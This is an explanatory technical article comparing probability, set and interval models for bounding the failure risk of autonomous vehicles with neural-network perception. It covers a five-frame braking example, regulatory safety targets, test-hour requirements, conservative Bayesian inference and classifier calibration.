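# Bounding the risk of failure in autonomous systems with learned perception and control: probabilities, sets and intervals compared

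## The control loop and three ways to describe its errors

An autonomous system is a machine, such as a self-driving car, a drone or a warehouse robot, that repeats a short cycle many times a second without a human operator. It senses its surroundings, estimates where it is and what is nearby, chooses an action and carries it out. Neural networks, programs that learn their behaviour from examples instead of following hand-written rules, now do much of the estimating and some of the choosing. A network can turn a camera image into "obstacle ahead" or "1.2 metres left of the centreline" better than hand-written rules can. But it is sometimes wrong, and nobody can predict when by inspecting its millions of parameters.

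Whoever is responsible for the safety of such a machine has to bound its risk of failure. They name a failure in advance, such as a collision or leaving the runway, set a horizon (the number of steps or the length of operation over which failures count), and give a figure that the true chance of failure does not exceed. The figure depends heavily on how the analyst describes the network's errors. Three descriptions are in use: a fixed probability for each outcome, a range for each probability, and a list of possible outcomes without probabilities. From the same test data, they can lead to a failure chance of three in a billion, one about eight times higher, or no assurance at all.

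### The loop

Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, write the cycle as four equations, with t counting the steps:

- Sensing: oₜ = g(sₜ, eₜ)
- Perception: ŝₜ = h(oₜ)
- Control: uₜ = π(ŝₜ)
- Dynamics: sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, uₜ)

The true state s consists of the facts that matter for safety, such as the car's position and speed and whether an obstacle is in its lane. The sensor reading o, a camera image or laser scan, depends on s and on e, which is everything else that affects the reading, such as low sun, rain, dirt on the lens and the colour of the obstacle. The network h turns the reading into an estimate ŝ ("s-hat"), the policy π maps the estimate to an action u, and the dynamics f give the next true state. The perception error is the gap between s and ŝ.

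The policy receives the estimate ŝ rather than the true state s, so when ŝ is wrong, even a flawless policy will choose the action that suits ŝ. The error also affects later estimates, because a wrong steering action changes where the next image is taken, and the network may be more or less accurate there. For both reasons, a network's error rate on a set of test images does not by itself give the accident rate.

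Peper and colleagues take the policy and the dynamics as known and assume that all the randomness enters through e, a draw from an unknown distribution. For a given true state, the estimate therefore varies only because e varies. Instead of modelling images with millions of pixels, an analyst can build a table with one row for each true state, recording how often each estimate occurs in that state. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, write Z(o | s) for the probability that perception outputs o when the true state is s. Their o is the network's output, which the equations above call ŝ, so in that notation the probability is Z(ŝ | s).

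Safety engineers have traditionally separated random failures, which belong to hardware, from systematic ones, which belong to software. A software bug is reproducible, so engineers are expected to fix it rather than include it in a failure rate. A neural network also always returns the same output for the same image, but Aravantinos and Schlicht (2020) argue in *Making the Relationship between Uncertainty Estimation and Safety Less Uncertain* that neural networks fall between the two categories. Shifting a pedestrian slightly within an image may change the output. Strictly, the two images differ, but so do two "identical" situations in which a piece of hardware first works and then fails, since its atoms are never in quite the same state. In both cases the differences are too small for the engineer to distinguish. This argument for using probabilities seems sound, provided the randomness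 is attributed to e and not to the network.

### Chance and ignorance

Uncertainty here can be *aleatoric*, meaning variation by chance, or *epistemic*, meaning ignorance that more information could remove. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference with a coin toss and the Swahili word "kichwa". Someone who speaks no Swahili may be as unsure whether the word means head or tail as about how a coin will land, but a dictionary can resolve only the uncertainty about the word.

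Badings, Simão and colleagues (2023) illustrate both kinds of uncertainty with cars in *Decision-making under uncertainty*. A car that accelerates twice with the same force does not reach exactly the same speed, because of small effects that no one can track, and this variation is chance. If a car's mass is known only to lie between 950 and 1,050 kg, the uncertainty is ignorance, because the car has one definite mass that a weighbridge would reveal. Perception errors involve both, since whether the detector misses the obstacle in the next frame is a matter of chance, and nobody knows exactly how large that chance is. Badings and colleagues describe such mixtures as epistemic uncertainty about aleatoric uncertainty, and these mixtures cause most of the difficulty in bounding failure.

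The line between the two depends on the model. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two classes of objects that overlap when only one feature is measured, so that some cases look like pure chance, but separate cleanly when a second feature is added. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) makes the same observation about noise in general and credits it to older work on engineering reliability. Suppose a detector's misses look random to an analyst who records only whether an obstacle was present. If she also records the angle of the sun, she may find that the obstacle was backlit in nearly all of them. Hüllermeier and Waegeman also point out that a more detailed description reduces the apparent randomness but requires more data.

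Whether more data reduces uncertainty depends on where the data comes from. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, shows this with a small example involving two places, 0 and 1, and a hidden bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Every training example comes from place 0, where the labels are coin flips unrelated to the bit. At place 1 the label equals the bit, so a single example from there would reveal it, while a billion more from place 0 would not help predict it. Young then lets a small share η of the data come from place 1 and proves that n examples help very little unless η is at least of the order of 1/n. Similarly, a million frames from dry roads may leave a car's miss rate in snow as uncertain as before. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) goes further and argues that the division into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty contains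 contradictions and needs replacing. The two terms are still useful for bounding failure, as long as whoever uses them states which model and which source of data they mean.

### The three models

Let X be a finite list of outcomes that exclude one another. For an obstacle detector X can be as short as {detected, missed}.

A *probability model* gives each outcome x one nonnegative number p(x), and these numbers sum to one. The probability of an event is the sum of p(x) over the outcomes in it.

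A *set model* consists of a subset C of X and the single assumption that the true outcome lies in C. An event is possible if it shares at least one outcome with C, and impossible otherwise. Possibility is not additive, so the union of two possible events is possible, but no more possible than either event alone.

An *interval-probability model* gives each outcome x a lower bound l(x) and an upper bound u(x), and admits every distribution p with l(x) ≤ p(x) ≤ u(x) for all x. These distributions form a *credal set*, the mathematical term for a set of distributions, usually a convex one. *Unifying Practical Uncertainty Representations* (Destercke, Dubois and Chojnacki, 2008) treats probability intervals as one of the simpler special cases of credal sets. Intervals take 2n numbers for n outcomes, while bounding every event separately takes 2ⁿ − 2. For ten outcomes, that is 20 numbers instead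 of 1,022.

Since probabilities must sum to one, the intervals constrain each other. At least one distribution satisfies them all if and only if the lower bounds sum to at most one and the upper bounds sum to at least one. Even then, some endpoints may be unattainable. In an example from Badings and colleagues, one successor state has probability in [0.5, 0.8] and the other in [0.2, 0.4]. The first state's probability cannot be 0.5, because the second's would also have to be 0.5, which is above its upper bound of 0.4. The first state's true minimum is therefore 0.6. Using 0.5 instead still gives a safe bound, but a looser one than necessary.

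Hüllermeier and Waegeman give two reasons not to express ignorance with a single distribution that treats all outcomes alike. First, such a distribution doesn't distinguish a coin that someone has tested and found fair from one they have never seen, since both get 50:50. Destercke and colleagues offer a natural alternative for a doubtful coin, which is to put the chance of heads between 1/4 and 3/4. Second, treating all outcomes alike gives different answers depending on how the outcome is measured. Suppose we know only that a cube's side is between 1 and 2 metres, and therefore that its volume is between 1 and 8 cubic metres. Spreading the probability evenly over the side gives a 50% chance that the side is shorter than 1.5 metres, but spreading it evenly over the volume gives a 34% chance.

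A credal set represents chance and ignorance separately. *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* (2026) describes the randomness within each distribution as the aleatoric part and the extent of the set as the epistemic part. The other two models are extreme cases of a credal set. If every interval shrinks to a point, the set contains a single distribution. If C has at least two outcomes, and the bounds are 0 and 1 for each outcome in C and 0 and 0 for the rest, the only information left is that the outcome lies in C.

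All three descriptions are possible in Scarbro and Mangal's setting. The first is a single fixed table Z of probabilities. The second, used in an earlier method by Carr and colleagues, discards the probabilities and keeps only which outputs are possible in which states. The third, which Scarbro and Mangal choose, lets each entry lie between bounds Z⁻ and Z⁺ estimated from labelled data. They also let the true table change within its bounds from step to step, so the guarantee does not require one unknown table to stay the same for the whole trip. Peper and colleagues choose intervals too, because they find that earlier proofs for vision-based systems assumed either errors with a fixed bound or one known distribution, and that both assumptions are too rigid for changing conditions.

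### Two meanings of "interval"

The word "interval" has two uses in this field, which are easy to confuse because both come with guarantees and appear in robotics papers.

In localisation, the task of working out where a robot is, an interval usually bounds a *value*. *Proving the existence of loops in robot trajectories* (2017) defines an interval as all real numbers between a lower and an upper limit, and extends ordinary arithmetic to such ranges. When one interval is subtracted from another, the lower limit of the result is the first interval's lower limit minus the second's upper limit, and the upper limit is the first's upper limit minus the second's lower limit. Suppose a laser range sensor accurate to ±3 cm measures 20.00 m to an obstacle, and a car needs between 17.5 and 18.5 m to stop. The remaining gap is [19.97, 20.03] − [17.5, 18.5] = [1.47, 2.53] metres. The car stops before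 the obstacle in every case the bounds allow, and the calculation uses no probabilities. An error interval of this kind is a one-dimensional set model.

Calafiore (2026), in *Set-Membership Localization via Range Measurements*, calls such errors "unknown-but-bounded" and says the bounds come from the physics of the sensor, the manufacturer's certificate, calibration data, or a statistical model cut off at, for example, three standard deviations. If the errors are normally distributed, a three-standard-deviation bound fails about once in 370 readings, which means regular failures on a sensor that takes several readings a second. When the bounds hold, the guarantee is absolute. *Set-theoretic Localization for Mobile Robots with Infrastructure-based Sensing* (2021) contrasts this guarantee with the confidence ellipsoids of the usual probabilistic methods, which contain the robot with some stated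 probability.

In interval Markov models, the interval bounds a probability. A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model in which each possible next state has a fixed probability that depends only on the current state and action. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) defines an interval MDP as one that replaces each of those probabilities with a lower and an upper bound. An interval of [0.012, 0.031] for a miss does not determine whether the next frame will be a miss, and it is not a range of distances in metres.

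### A stopped obstacle and five frames

A small example shows how much the three models can differ. A car approaches a stopped obstacle, and its camera takes five frames while there is still room to brake. If the detector finds the obstacle in at least one frame, the car brakes in time; otherwise it crashes. The crash is the failure, and the five frames are the horizon. The detector may compute a graded score internally, but only whether it detects or misses the obstacle matters here. This is in line with Aravantinos and Schlicht's remark that, for safety, a fault is either present or absent. In a test on 1,000 labelled frames with an obstacle in view, the detector missed the obstacle in 20.

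With a probability model, the analyst sets the chance of a miss to 20/1,000 = 0.02 and treats the frames as independent. The chance of a crash is then 0.02⁵ = 3.2 × 10⁻⁹, or about one in 310 million such approaches. An analyst who gives this figure is claiming that 0.02 is the true rate and that a miss in one frame doesn't change the chance of a miss in the next.

An interval-probability model accounts for the uncertainty in a miss rate estimated from 1,000 frames. A standard 95% confidence interval for 20 misses in 1,000 runs from about 0.012 to 0.031. If the chance of a miss is at the unrounded upper end, 0.0307, in every frame, the chance of a crash is about 2.7 × 10⁻⁸, or one in 37 million. The upper end is only about 1.5 times the estimated miss rate, but raising it to the fifth power makes the chance of a crash more than eight times as large. The lower end gives about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, so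 the data leave the answer uncertain by a factor of roughly a hundred. The 95% confidence level means that, over repeated draws of 1,000 frames, 95% of intervals computed this way would contain the true rate. The bound on the chance of a crash also requires the chance of a miss to stay below the upper end in each frame, whatever happened in earlier frames, and a count over separately labelled frames doesn't show whether it does.

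The bare set model {detected, missed} allows all 32 possible sequences of five results, including five misses, so it cannot rule out the crash. It assigns no weights to the sequences, so it does not imply that the chance of a crash is 1 in 32. The model contains no information beyond the fact that the detector can miss, which the 20 misses already show.

A stronger set model adds the rule that the detector never misses more than twice in a row. This leaves 24 of the 32 sequences and excludes the one with five misses, so the crash is impossible under this model. A probability above zero cannot give that guarantee, but the guarantee depends entirely on the rule. Three misses in a row on any approach would refute the rule, even if the car then braked in time.

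This last answer also conflicts with the first. If misses were independent with probability 0.02, three or more in a row would occur in about one approach in 42,000, so the rule would be false. Accepting the rule means believing that a detection is certain after two misses in a row, which is a strong claim about how frames depend on each other. The two answers therefore describe detectors that behave differently, and the set model's "impossible" is not a stricter version of "three in a billion". At most one of the descriptions can be true of the detector in the car.

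## Stating the safety claim and the evidence it needs

Engineers can test which description of the detector is right only if each belongs to a claim precise enough to be proved wrong. "The car is safe" and "the detector is 98% accurate" are not precise enough. Aravantinos and Schlicht point out that engineers can call a whole car, plane or train safe, but never a neural network on its own, because the harm caused by a wrong output depends on the rest of the machine. A safety claim therefore starts with something that happens to the whole machine, and requirements for the network come later.

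### What a claim has to contain

A checkable claim about the braking car could be: "On dry roads in daylight, at up to 50 km/h, the probability that the car hits a stopped obstacle in an hour of driving is at most one in ten million, with 95% confidence." It specifies a failure, operating conditions, a time horizon, a probability bound and a confidence level.

The safety claim must define failure precisely, including whether a touch at walking pace counts as a collision. Component faults need equally precise definitions. Aravantinos and Schlicht replace the usual "false negative" with a separate fault for each kind of object missed, and they distinguish heading errors of up to 5° from those of up to 10°, since the two may have very different consequences.

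The probability of failure depends on the horizon, such as one approach or one hour. If the car in the five-frame example meets two stopped obstacles an hour, its upper figure of 2.7 × 10⁻⁸ per approach becomes 5.4 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. Small hourly rates also add up over a fleet. If ten thousand cars each drive 3,000 hours a year, they drive 30 million hours in total, so a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour means about three failures a year.

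Hourly rates can also obscure a short period of high risk. Aviation regulators use an average probability per flight hour, and the FAA's guidance on aircraft system safety, *AC 25.1309-1B*, includes a section on calculating it. If a fault can do harm only during the landing of a ten-hour flight, an average of 10⁻⁹ per hour allows a probability of 10⁻⁸ in the last few minutes.

Regulators use the term *operational design domain* for the conditions in which the manufacturer designed the system to operate, such as places, weather and times of day. A failure probability also depends on how often each condition occurs, because the failure rate is an average over the domain. Two cars may both stay within "daylight, dry roads", but if one commutes into the low sun every morning, it will have a different failure rate.

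### Three forms of claim

The bound and the confidence level depend on the form of the claim. In the table, T is the horizon, eₜ the perception error at step t, E a set of errors, and D the data from which the analyst computes the bound.

| Claim | Statement | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Probability claim | P(failure within T) ≤ β | Error probabilities that the analyst treats as known |
| Set claim | If eₜ is in E at every step up to T, no failure occurs | A proof, and a reason to believe that errors stay in E |
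| Nested claim | P over D [ P(failure within T) ≤ β ] ≥ 1 − α | Data drawn from the conditions of operation |

Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, use sets to state a safety claim for an automatic emergency brake. They call the set of safe states S and require EB(S) ⊆ S, which means that braking from any state in S leaves the car in S. They also give a weaker requirement in words, that the brake prevent accidents "at least up to some tolerable quantity". The formula does not allow for a tolerable quantity, so a designer who wants one needs to add a probability to the claim.

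The simplest approach is to bound the probability that an error leaves E. A system with a proven set claim can fail only if this happens, so its probability of failure is no higher. If the error in each reading leaves E with probability at most δ, the probability that any does so over T readings is at most Tδ, whether or not the readings are independent. For a sensor that takes ten readings a second, meeting a target of 10⁻⁷ per hour with this bound requires a δ of about 2.8 × 10⁻¹², or one reading in 360 billion. Errors exceed the three-standard-deviation cut-off that Calafiore mentions in about one reading in 370.

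In the nested claim, the inner probability, β, concerns what happens on the road, and the outer one, α, concerns chance variation in the collected data. If the test campaign were repeated many times, at most a share α of the repetitions would produce a bound that is too low. Interval-probability models lead naturally to claims of this form because they estimate the interval from data and use its upper end to calculate β.

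A claim of "10⁻⁹ with 95% confidence" limits the chance of failure, averaged over campaigns, only to below α + β, which here is a little over 5% rather than roughly 10⁻⁹. In the 5% of campaigns where the bound is wrong, the guarantee places no limit on the true failure probability, which could be anything up to one. A wrong bound is probably wrong by a modest factor, not by a factor of a billion, but concluding this requires a further belief about the system that the nested claim doesn't contain.

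### Where the numerical targets come from

Among the rules and standards for autonomous vehicles and aircraft, only aviation's long-standing system-safety guidance sets a numerical safety target that designers are expected to meet. The EU gives a number as an example, and the rest call for a safety argument instead.

Aviation limits the probability of each catastrophic failure condition, roughly one that would destroy the aircraft, to 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. *AMJ 25.1309*, guidance from Europe's former Joint Aviation Authorities, derives this limit from past accident rates. Serious accidents had occurred about once per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them, which gave a target of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour for all systems together. Nobody could check that total before analysing every system, so the guidance assumes, "arbitrarily" in its own word, that an aircraft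 has about a hundred potentially catastrophic failure conditions, and gives each an equal share of the target. The International Federation of Airworthiness repeats this calculation and reports that the EU's aviation regulator, EASA, plans to apply the 10⁻⁹ limit to electric air taxis carrying passengers over congested areas.

The 10⁻⁹ target has never applied to software in the way it applies to a valve or a generator. Aravantinos and Schlicht explain that engineers should fix a reproducible bug instead of counting it, so standards prescribe a process instead of a failure rate, and the process becomes stricter as the consequences of failure become more serious. In cars, ISO 26262 recommends more demanding measures of test coverage at higher integrity levels, and DO-178C takes a similar approach for aircraft software. An aircraft can therefore meet the target on paper even though the calculation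 includes no failure rate for its software. This was tolerable when engineers could trace each line of code to written requirements, but a trained network has no equivalent lines of code.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (European Commission, 2022), which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles, forbids "unreasonable risk", defined as a higher overall risk than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. A footnote adds that 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation "could be considered" as a criterion for market introduction. In *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426*, the guidance from the Commission's research centre, Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues (2024) stress that this figure is only one example. Manufacturers set their own criteria, may count per kilometre or per trip, and need not use accident data from services that aren't truly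 comparable. The Commission amended the rules in March 2026 through *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (European Commission, 2026) but left the footnote unchanged.

The same regulation's set claims are much firmer. Up to 60 km/h, the vehicle must avoid hitting an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses at no more than 5 km/h. It must also avoid hitting vehicles that cut in, provided they were visible for at least 0.72 seconds before cutting in and the time to collision is above a threshold. For ordinary vehicles, the published thresholds fit the formula v/(2β) + ρ + τ/2, where v is the closing speed, β here is a braking deceleration of 6 m/s², ρ is a delay of 0.1 seconds and τ is the 0.3 seconds that the brakes take to reach full force. At a closing speed of 60 km/h, this gives 1.64 seconds. The 2026 amendment goes further for automated parking at up to 30 km/h, requiring the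 car to avoid all collisions with road users or obstacles in its path. One collision under the listed conditions breaks these rules, whereas showing that a rate exceeds 10⁻⁷ would take more than one fatality.

The United Nations' rules for driverless vehicles rely on a safety argument rather than a numerical target. Its vehicle-standards forum adopted the first international regulation for driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle rules, lists it as Regulation No. 185. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the regulation would enter into force about a month later and that an automated system must at least match a competent human driver. The manufacturer shows this with a *safety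 case*, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough for the market.

GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* records a proposal to treat "competent driver" as a general concept, let manufacturers explain how they apply it, and presume no single approach to be better than another. Two manufacturers could therefore satisfy the same regulation with bounds that differ by a factor of ten, or with no overall bound. Guidance on the regulation was still a draft in the spring, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) gave mid-September as the date for the next version to go before the responsible working party.

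The industry standards also don't set a figure. ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise without any fault, such as a camera dazzled by low sun, and leaves developers to choose and justify their own acceptance criteria. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers AI components in road vehicles and calls for safety requirements, evidence and an assurance argument connecting them. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, lists the topics a safety case must address but sets no acceptable level of risk. EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning comes closest to requiring a number, since applicants must quantify how well a network generalises beyond its training data. The failure probability that the aircraft must meet still comes from the older system rules.

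Aviation's process standard for machine learning is called ARP6983 at SAE and ED-324 at EUROCAE, SAE's European counterpart. Comments on a draft closed in mid-September 2025, according to EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). Committee slides from SAE International (2025) listed a target publication date of June 2026, while EUROCAE's working group page listed a target of 31 December 2026.

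### How many hours without a failure

The most direct evidence for a failure probability is to run the system and count. Suppose each hour of operation fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of n hours without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. After a clean run, an analyst working at 95% confidence rules out every p for which such a run had at most a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≤ ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so the smallest p that the analyst can rule out is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. (When failures do occur, exact binomial intervals do the same job.)

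To support 10⁻⁹ per hour, n must be about 3 billion hours. One vehicle would need some 342,000 years, and a thousand vehicles running day and night would need 342. The EU's indicative 10⁻⁷ takes 30 million hours, which the same thousand vehicles could cover in about three and a half years. A large operator could accumulate those hours, though mostly after launch and only if the software stays the same, because each retrained network is strictly a new system and its count starts again at zero.

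Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% increases the required hours from 3/p to 4.6/p, about 1.5 times as many, while a bound ten times lower requires ten times as many hours.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued against using testing to establish the level of reliability that such software needs. They also rejected the alternative of building several moderately reliable versions of a program and multiplying their failure probabilities. The product is valid only if the versions fail independently, and showing independence at this level takes as much testing as showing the reliability directly.

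Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year by Bayesian reasoning, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. A Bayesian starts from a *prior*, a distribution that describes belief about the failure rate before the test, and updates it on the results. If the prior treats all failure rates as equally likely and the system then runs for t hours without failing, it has only a one-half chance of running another t hours without failing.

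*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates how far autonomous cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so demonstrating that rate with 95% confidence takes 275 million miles without a fatality. A hundred cars driving non-stop at 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years. At that speed, the human rate is about 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, not far above the EU's figure. A fleet of 3,000 cars, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would finish in under two years, so the distance needed to test against the human average is now feasible. The distance needed to support a claim of 10⁻⁹ is not, and a regulator who has to decide before the fleet is on the road can't wait for evidence from either test.

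### Starting from a prior belief

These calculations leave out what was known before the test. An engineer who has reviewed the design and used a proof to check a simple backup brake believes some failure rates are more plausible than others. But writing that belief as a full distribution is risky, because details nobody can justify, such as the exact shape of the curve near zero, may determine the answer.

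*Conservative Bayesian inference* addresses this problem. Strigini, who co-wrote the pessimistic 1993 paper, helped develop it. The assessor states only the beliefs she can defend, and the method uses the worst prior consistent with them. In *Software Fault-Freeness and Reliability Predictions* (2013), Strigini and Andrey Povyakalo used a single belief, the probability that a program has no faults. If that probability is 90%, then after any failure-free run the program has at least a 97% chance of surviving another run of the same length, compared with 50% under the prior that treats all failure rates alike.

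No one can hold that belief about a detector that has already missed 20 frames in 1,000. Xingyu Zhao, Strigini and colleagues used a weaker one for road testing in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019). The assessor believes with probability θ that the vehicle's failure rate is no higher than ε, a value well below the target b. Nothing more about the prior matters if no failure occurs. The worst prior then puts θ exactly at ε and the remaining 1 − θ just above b, because among the rates that miss the target, that one makes a clean run most likely. After n hours without failure, the belief that the target holds is at least

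θe^(−εn) / [θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−bn)]

With a target of 10⁻⁷ per hour and ε a tenth of that, the hours needed to reach 95% belief are as follows:

| Prior belief θ that the rate is at most 10⁻⁸ | Failure-free hours needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 33 million |
| 80% | 17 million |
| 90% | 8.3 million |
| 94% | 2.1 million |
| 95% | 0 |

An assessor who starts with 50% confidence in the claim still needs the 30 million hours given by the rule of three. At 90% she needs almost three quarters fewer, and at 95% she needs no test because she already believes the claim. Her prior confidence must also be in a rate well below the target. If she is 90% sure that the rate is below 10⁻⁷ but can't say how far below, ε equals b and her worst-case confidence stays at 90% however long the car drives.

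The 95% here is a degree of belief about this vehicle, not the share of test campaigns that would give a correct bound, so it isn't interchangeable with the 1 − α of a nested claim. It does give the probability that this vehicle misses its target, which the nested claim doesn't, but that probability is only as reliable as θ. To support θ for conventional software, assessors can point to decades of experience with programs written under similar rules. No such record connects the way engineers train a network with failure rates near 10⁻⁸, and building one would take the same hours that are already lacking. The method seems most useful where θ rests on something other than the network, such as a simple, separately verified brake controller.

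### What component models put in place of test hours

Most engineers faced with this gap measure the more frequent events that combine to cause the rare failure, instead of trying to observe the failure itself. This appears to save a lot of testing. In the five-frame example, a thousand labelled frames and a short calculation gave a bound of 2.7 × 10⁻⁸ on the chance of a crash per approach. Showing the same bound by driving would take about 110 million approaches without a crash.

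The thousand frames contain less information than 110 million approaches would, and assumptions make up the difference: that the frames represent the road, that one detection is enough for the car to stop in time, and, most importantly, that earlier misses never push the chance of another miss above its bound. Suppose glare blinds the camera for all five frames in one approach in a million. The chance of a crash is then at least 10⁻⁶, 37 times the bound, and a thousand separately labelled frames would almost certainly show no sign of this failure.

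The European guidance accepts such models, with reservations. Ciuffo and colleagues describe a method in which the manufacturer simulates many traffic scenarios, includes validated models of the sensors' limitations, and weights each scenario by how often it occurs. They expect the remaining risk to come mostly from rare conditions, warn that adding up the separate risks can lead to wrong conclusions, and recommend combining the numbers with qualitative arguments. The risk estimate then relies on the weights and sensor models in place of the missing hours, and both are hardest to check for rare conditions.

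A set claim rests on a proof that covers every sequence of errors inside E, including those that would occur once in a billion hours, so the analyst doesn't need to know how often they occur. The analyst must still justify the assumption that errors never leave E. For a laser range sensor, physics and a manufacturer's certificate can support that assumption. For a neural network, the only evidence is usually a record of past errors. By the rule of three, even a million independent readings without an error outside E rule out only rates above three exits per million readings, which is about one exit every nine hours at ten readings a second.

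## Measuring the errors of an image classifier

An image classifier is a network that assigns each image to one of a fixed list of classes. To build a record of its past errors, people must label images, which is slow and expensive. The classifier also gives each answer a score that looks like the probability that the answer is right. Analysts can't use this score to avoid counting errors, because checking its accuracy also takes labelled images, and even an accurate score isn't the probability that a failure calculation needs.

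### The network's own confidence

The last layer of a classifier computes a raw score z for each class. The *softmax* function turns the raw scores into positive numbers that sum to one:

pₖ = exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T, the *temperature*, is normally 1. An image with raw scores of 4 for "obstacle" and 0 for "clear" then gets a softmax score of 98% for "obstacle". Training fits the scores to the labels of the training images, but does not guarantee that predictions scored at 98% will be correct 98% of the time on new images.

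*Temperature scaling* adjusts the scores after training. The engineer picks the T that best fits a separate set of labelled images. With T = 2, the 98% becomes 88%. The class with the highest score stays the same, so the network makes the same errors as before.

Other methods estimate how much the answer depends on chance in training. For a *deep ensemble*, the engineer trains several networks, often five, on the same images from different random starting points and averages their scores. Where the networks disagree, the training images evidently did not settle the answer. A *Bayesian neural network* replaces each weight (an adjustable parameter) with a probability distribution. The engineer chooses a prior for the weights, updates it on the training images and averages the predictions over the resulting distribution. The exact update is infeasible for large networks, and a common approximation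 stores a mean and a variance for each weight, which doubles the number of parameters. *Dropout sampling* is less computationally demanding. The engineer runs the same image through one network several times, each time with a random selection of units switched off, and uses the spread of the results as a measure of uncertainty.

Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, explain why ensembles have usually done better than the other two. The usual Bayesian approximations and dropout produce small variations on a single solution, while separately trained networks reach quite different ones. But the networks in an ensemble still share their training images. If none of those images shows a pedestrian in dark clothes at night, all five networks can give the same wrong answer when one appears.

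### A calibrated detector that misses pedestrians

A classifier is *calibrated* if its scores match the observed frequencies, so that among all images with a score of 80% for a class, 80% belong to it. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026), in *CalArena*, write this as

P(Y = k | f(X)) = f(X)ₖ for every class k

where X is the image, Y its true class and f(X) the list of scores. A weaker version checks only the highest score against the accuracy.

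The usual measure of miscalibration is the *expected calibration error*, or ECE. The analyst sorts the test images into bins by their highest score and averages the gap between score and accuracy, weighting each bin by its share of the images:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − mean score_b|

The expected calibration error depends on the choice of bins, and a low value doesn't make a classifier useful. As Berta and colleagues point out, a classifier can be roughly calibrated while ignoring the image. If a tenth of all frames contain an obstacle, a classifier that assigns every frame a 10% chance is calibrated, but its output doesn't distinguish frames with obstacles from frames without them.

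A good detector can be perfectly calibrated and still dangerous. Suppose the 1,000 obstacle frames from the braking example belong to a test set of 10,000, and the detector gives only two different scores:

| Detector output | Obstacle present | Road clear | Score for "obstacle" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Obstacle" | 980 | 20 | 98% |
| "Clear" | 20 | 8,980 | 0.22% |

An obstacle is present in 980 of the 1,000 frames with a score of 98% and in 20 of the 9,000 frames with a score of 0.22%. Both scores match the frequencies, so the ECE is zero.

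Suppose that 900 of the obstacles are vehicles and 100 are pedestrians, and that 18 of the 20 misses are pedestrians. The scores are still perfectly calibrated, because calibration compares a score with the average over all frames that receive it. Yet the detector misses 18% of pedestrians and 0.2% of vehicles. If misses are independent between frames, the chance of missing a pedestrian five times in a row is 0.18⁵, or about one in 5,300. This is about 59,000 times the chance calculated from the pooled miss rate of 2%, which is 3.2 × 10⁻⁹.

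The example also shows that a calibrated score gives the reverse of the conditional probability needed for a failure calculation. The score gives the probability of an obstacle when the detector outputs "clear", here 0.22%. To calculate how often the car crashes, the analyst needs the probability that the detector outputs "clear" when there is an obstacle, which is 2%. Converting one into the other requires knowing how common obstacles are. If they appeared in 1% of frames instead of 10%, the correct score for a "clear" output would fall from 0.22% to about 0.02%, though the detector would still miss 2% of obstacles.

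### How good the scores are now

Older networks were typically overconfident, but some newer ones are underconfident. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, compared three recent image classifiers with three established ones on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. ConvNeXt, one of the recent networks, was right 86.2% of the time and had an ECE of 0.094. The older Vision Transformer was less accurate, at 81.8%, but better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.038. Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016 and the Vision Transformer's to 0.021. More flexible corrections reduced the errors further, although all of them could worsen calibration on severely altered images.

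Ensembles no longer have a clear advantage in calibration. Lafage, Laurent and colleagues (2025), in *Torch-Uncertainty*, tested several methods on MUAD, a set of driving scenes in which the network labels every pixel:

| Method | Overlap with the true regions | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 71.6% | 0.51% |
| Dropout sampling, 10 runs | 68.8% | 1.52% |
| Ensemble of 4 networks | 74.9% | 1.58% |

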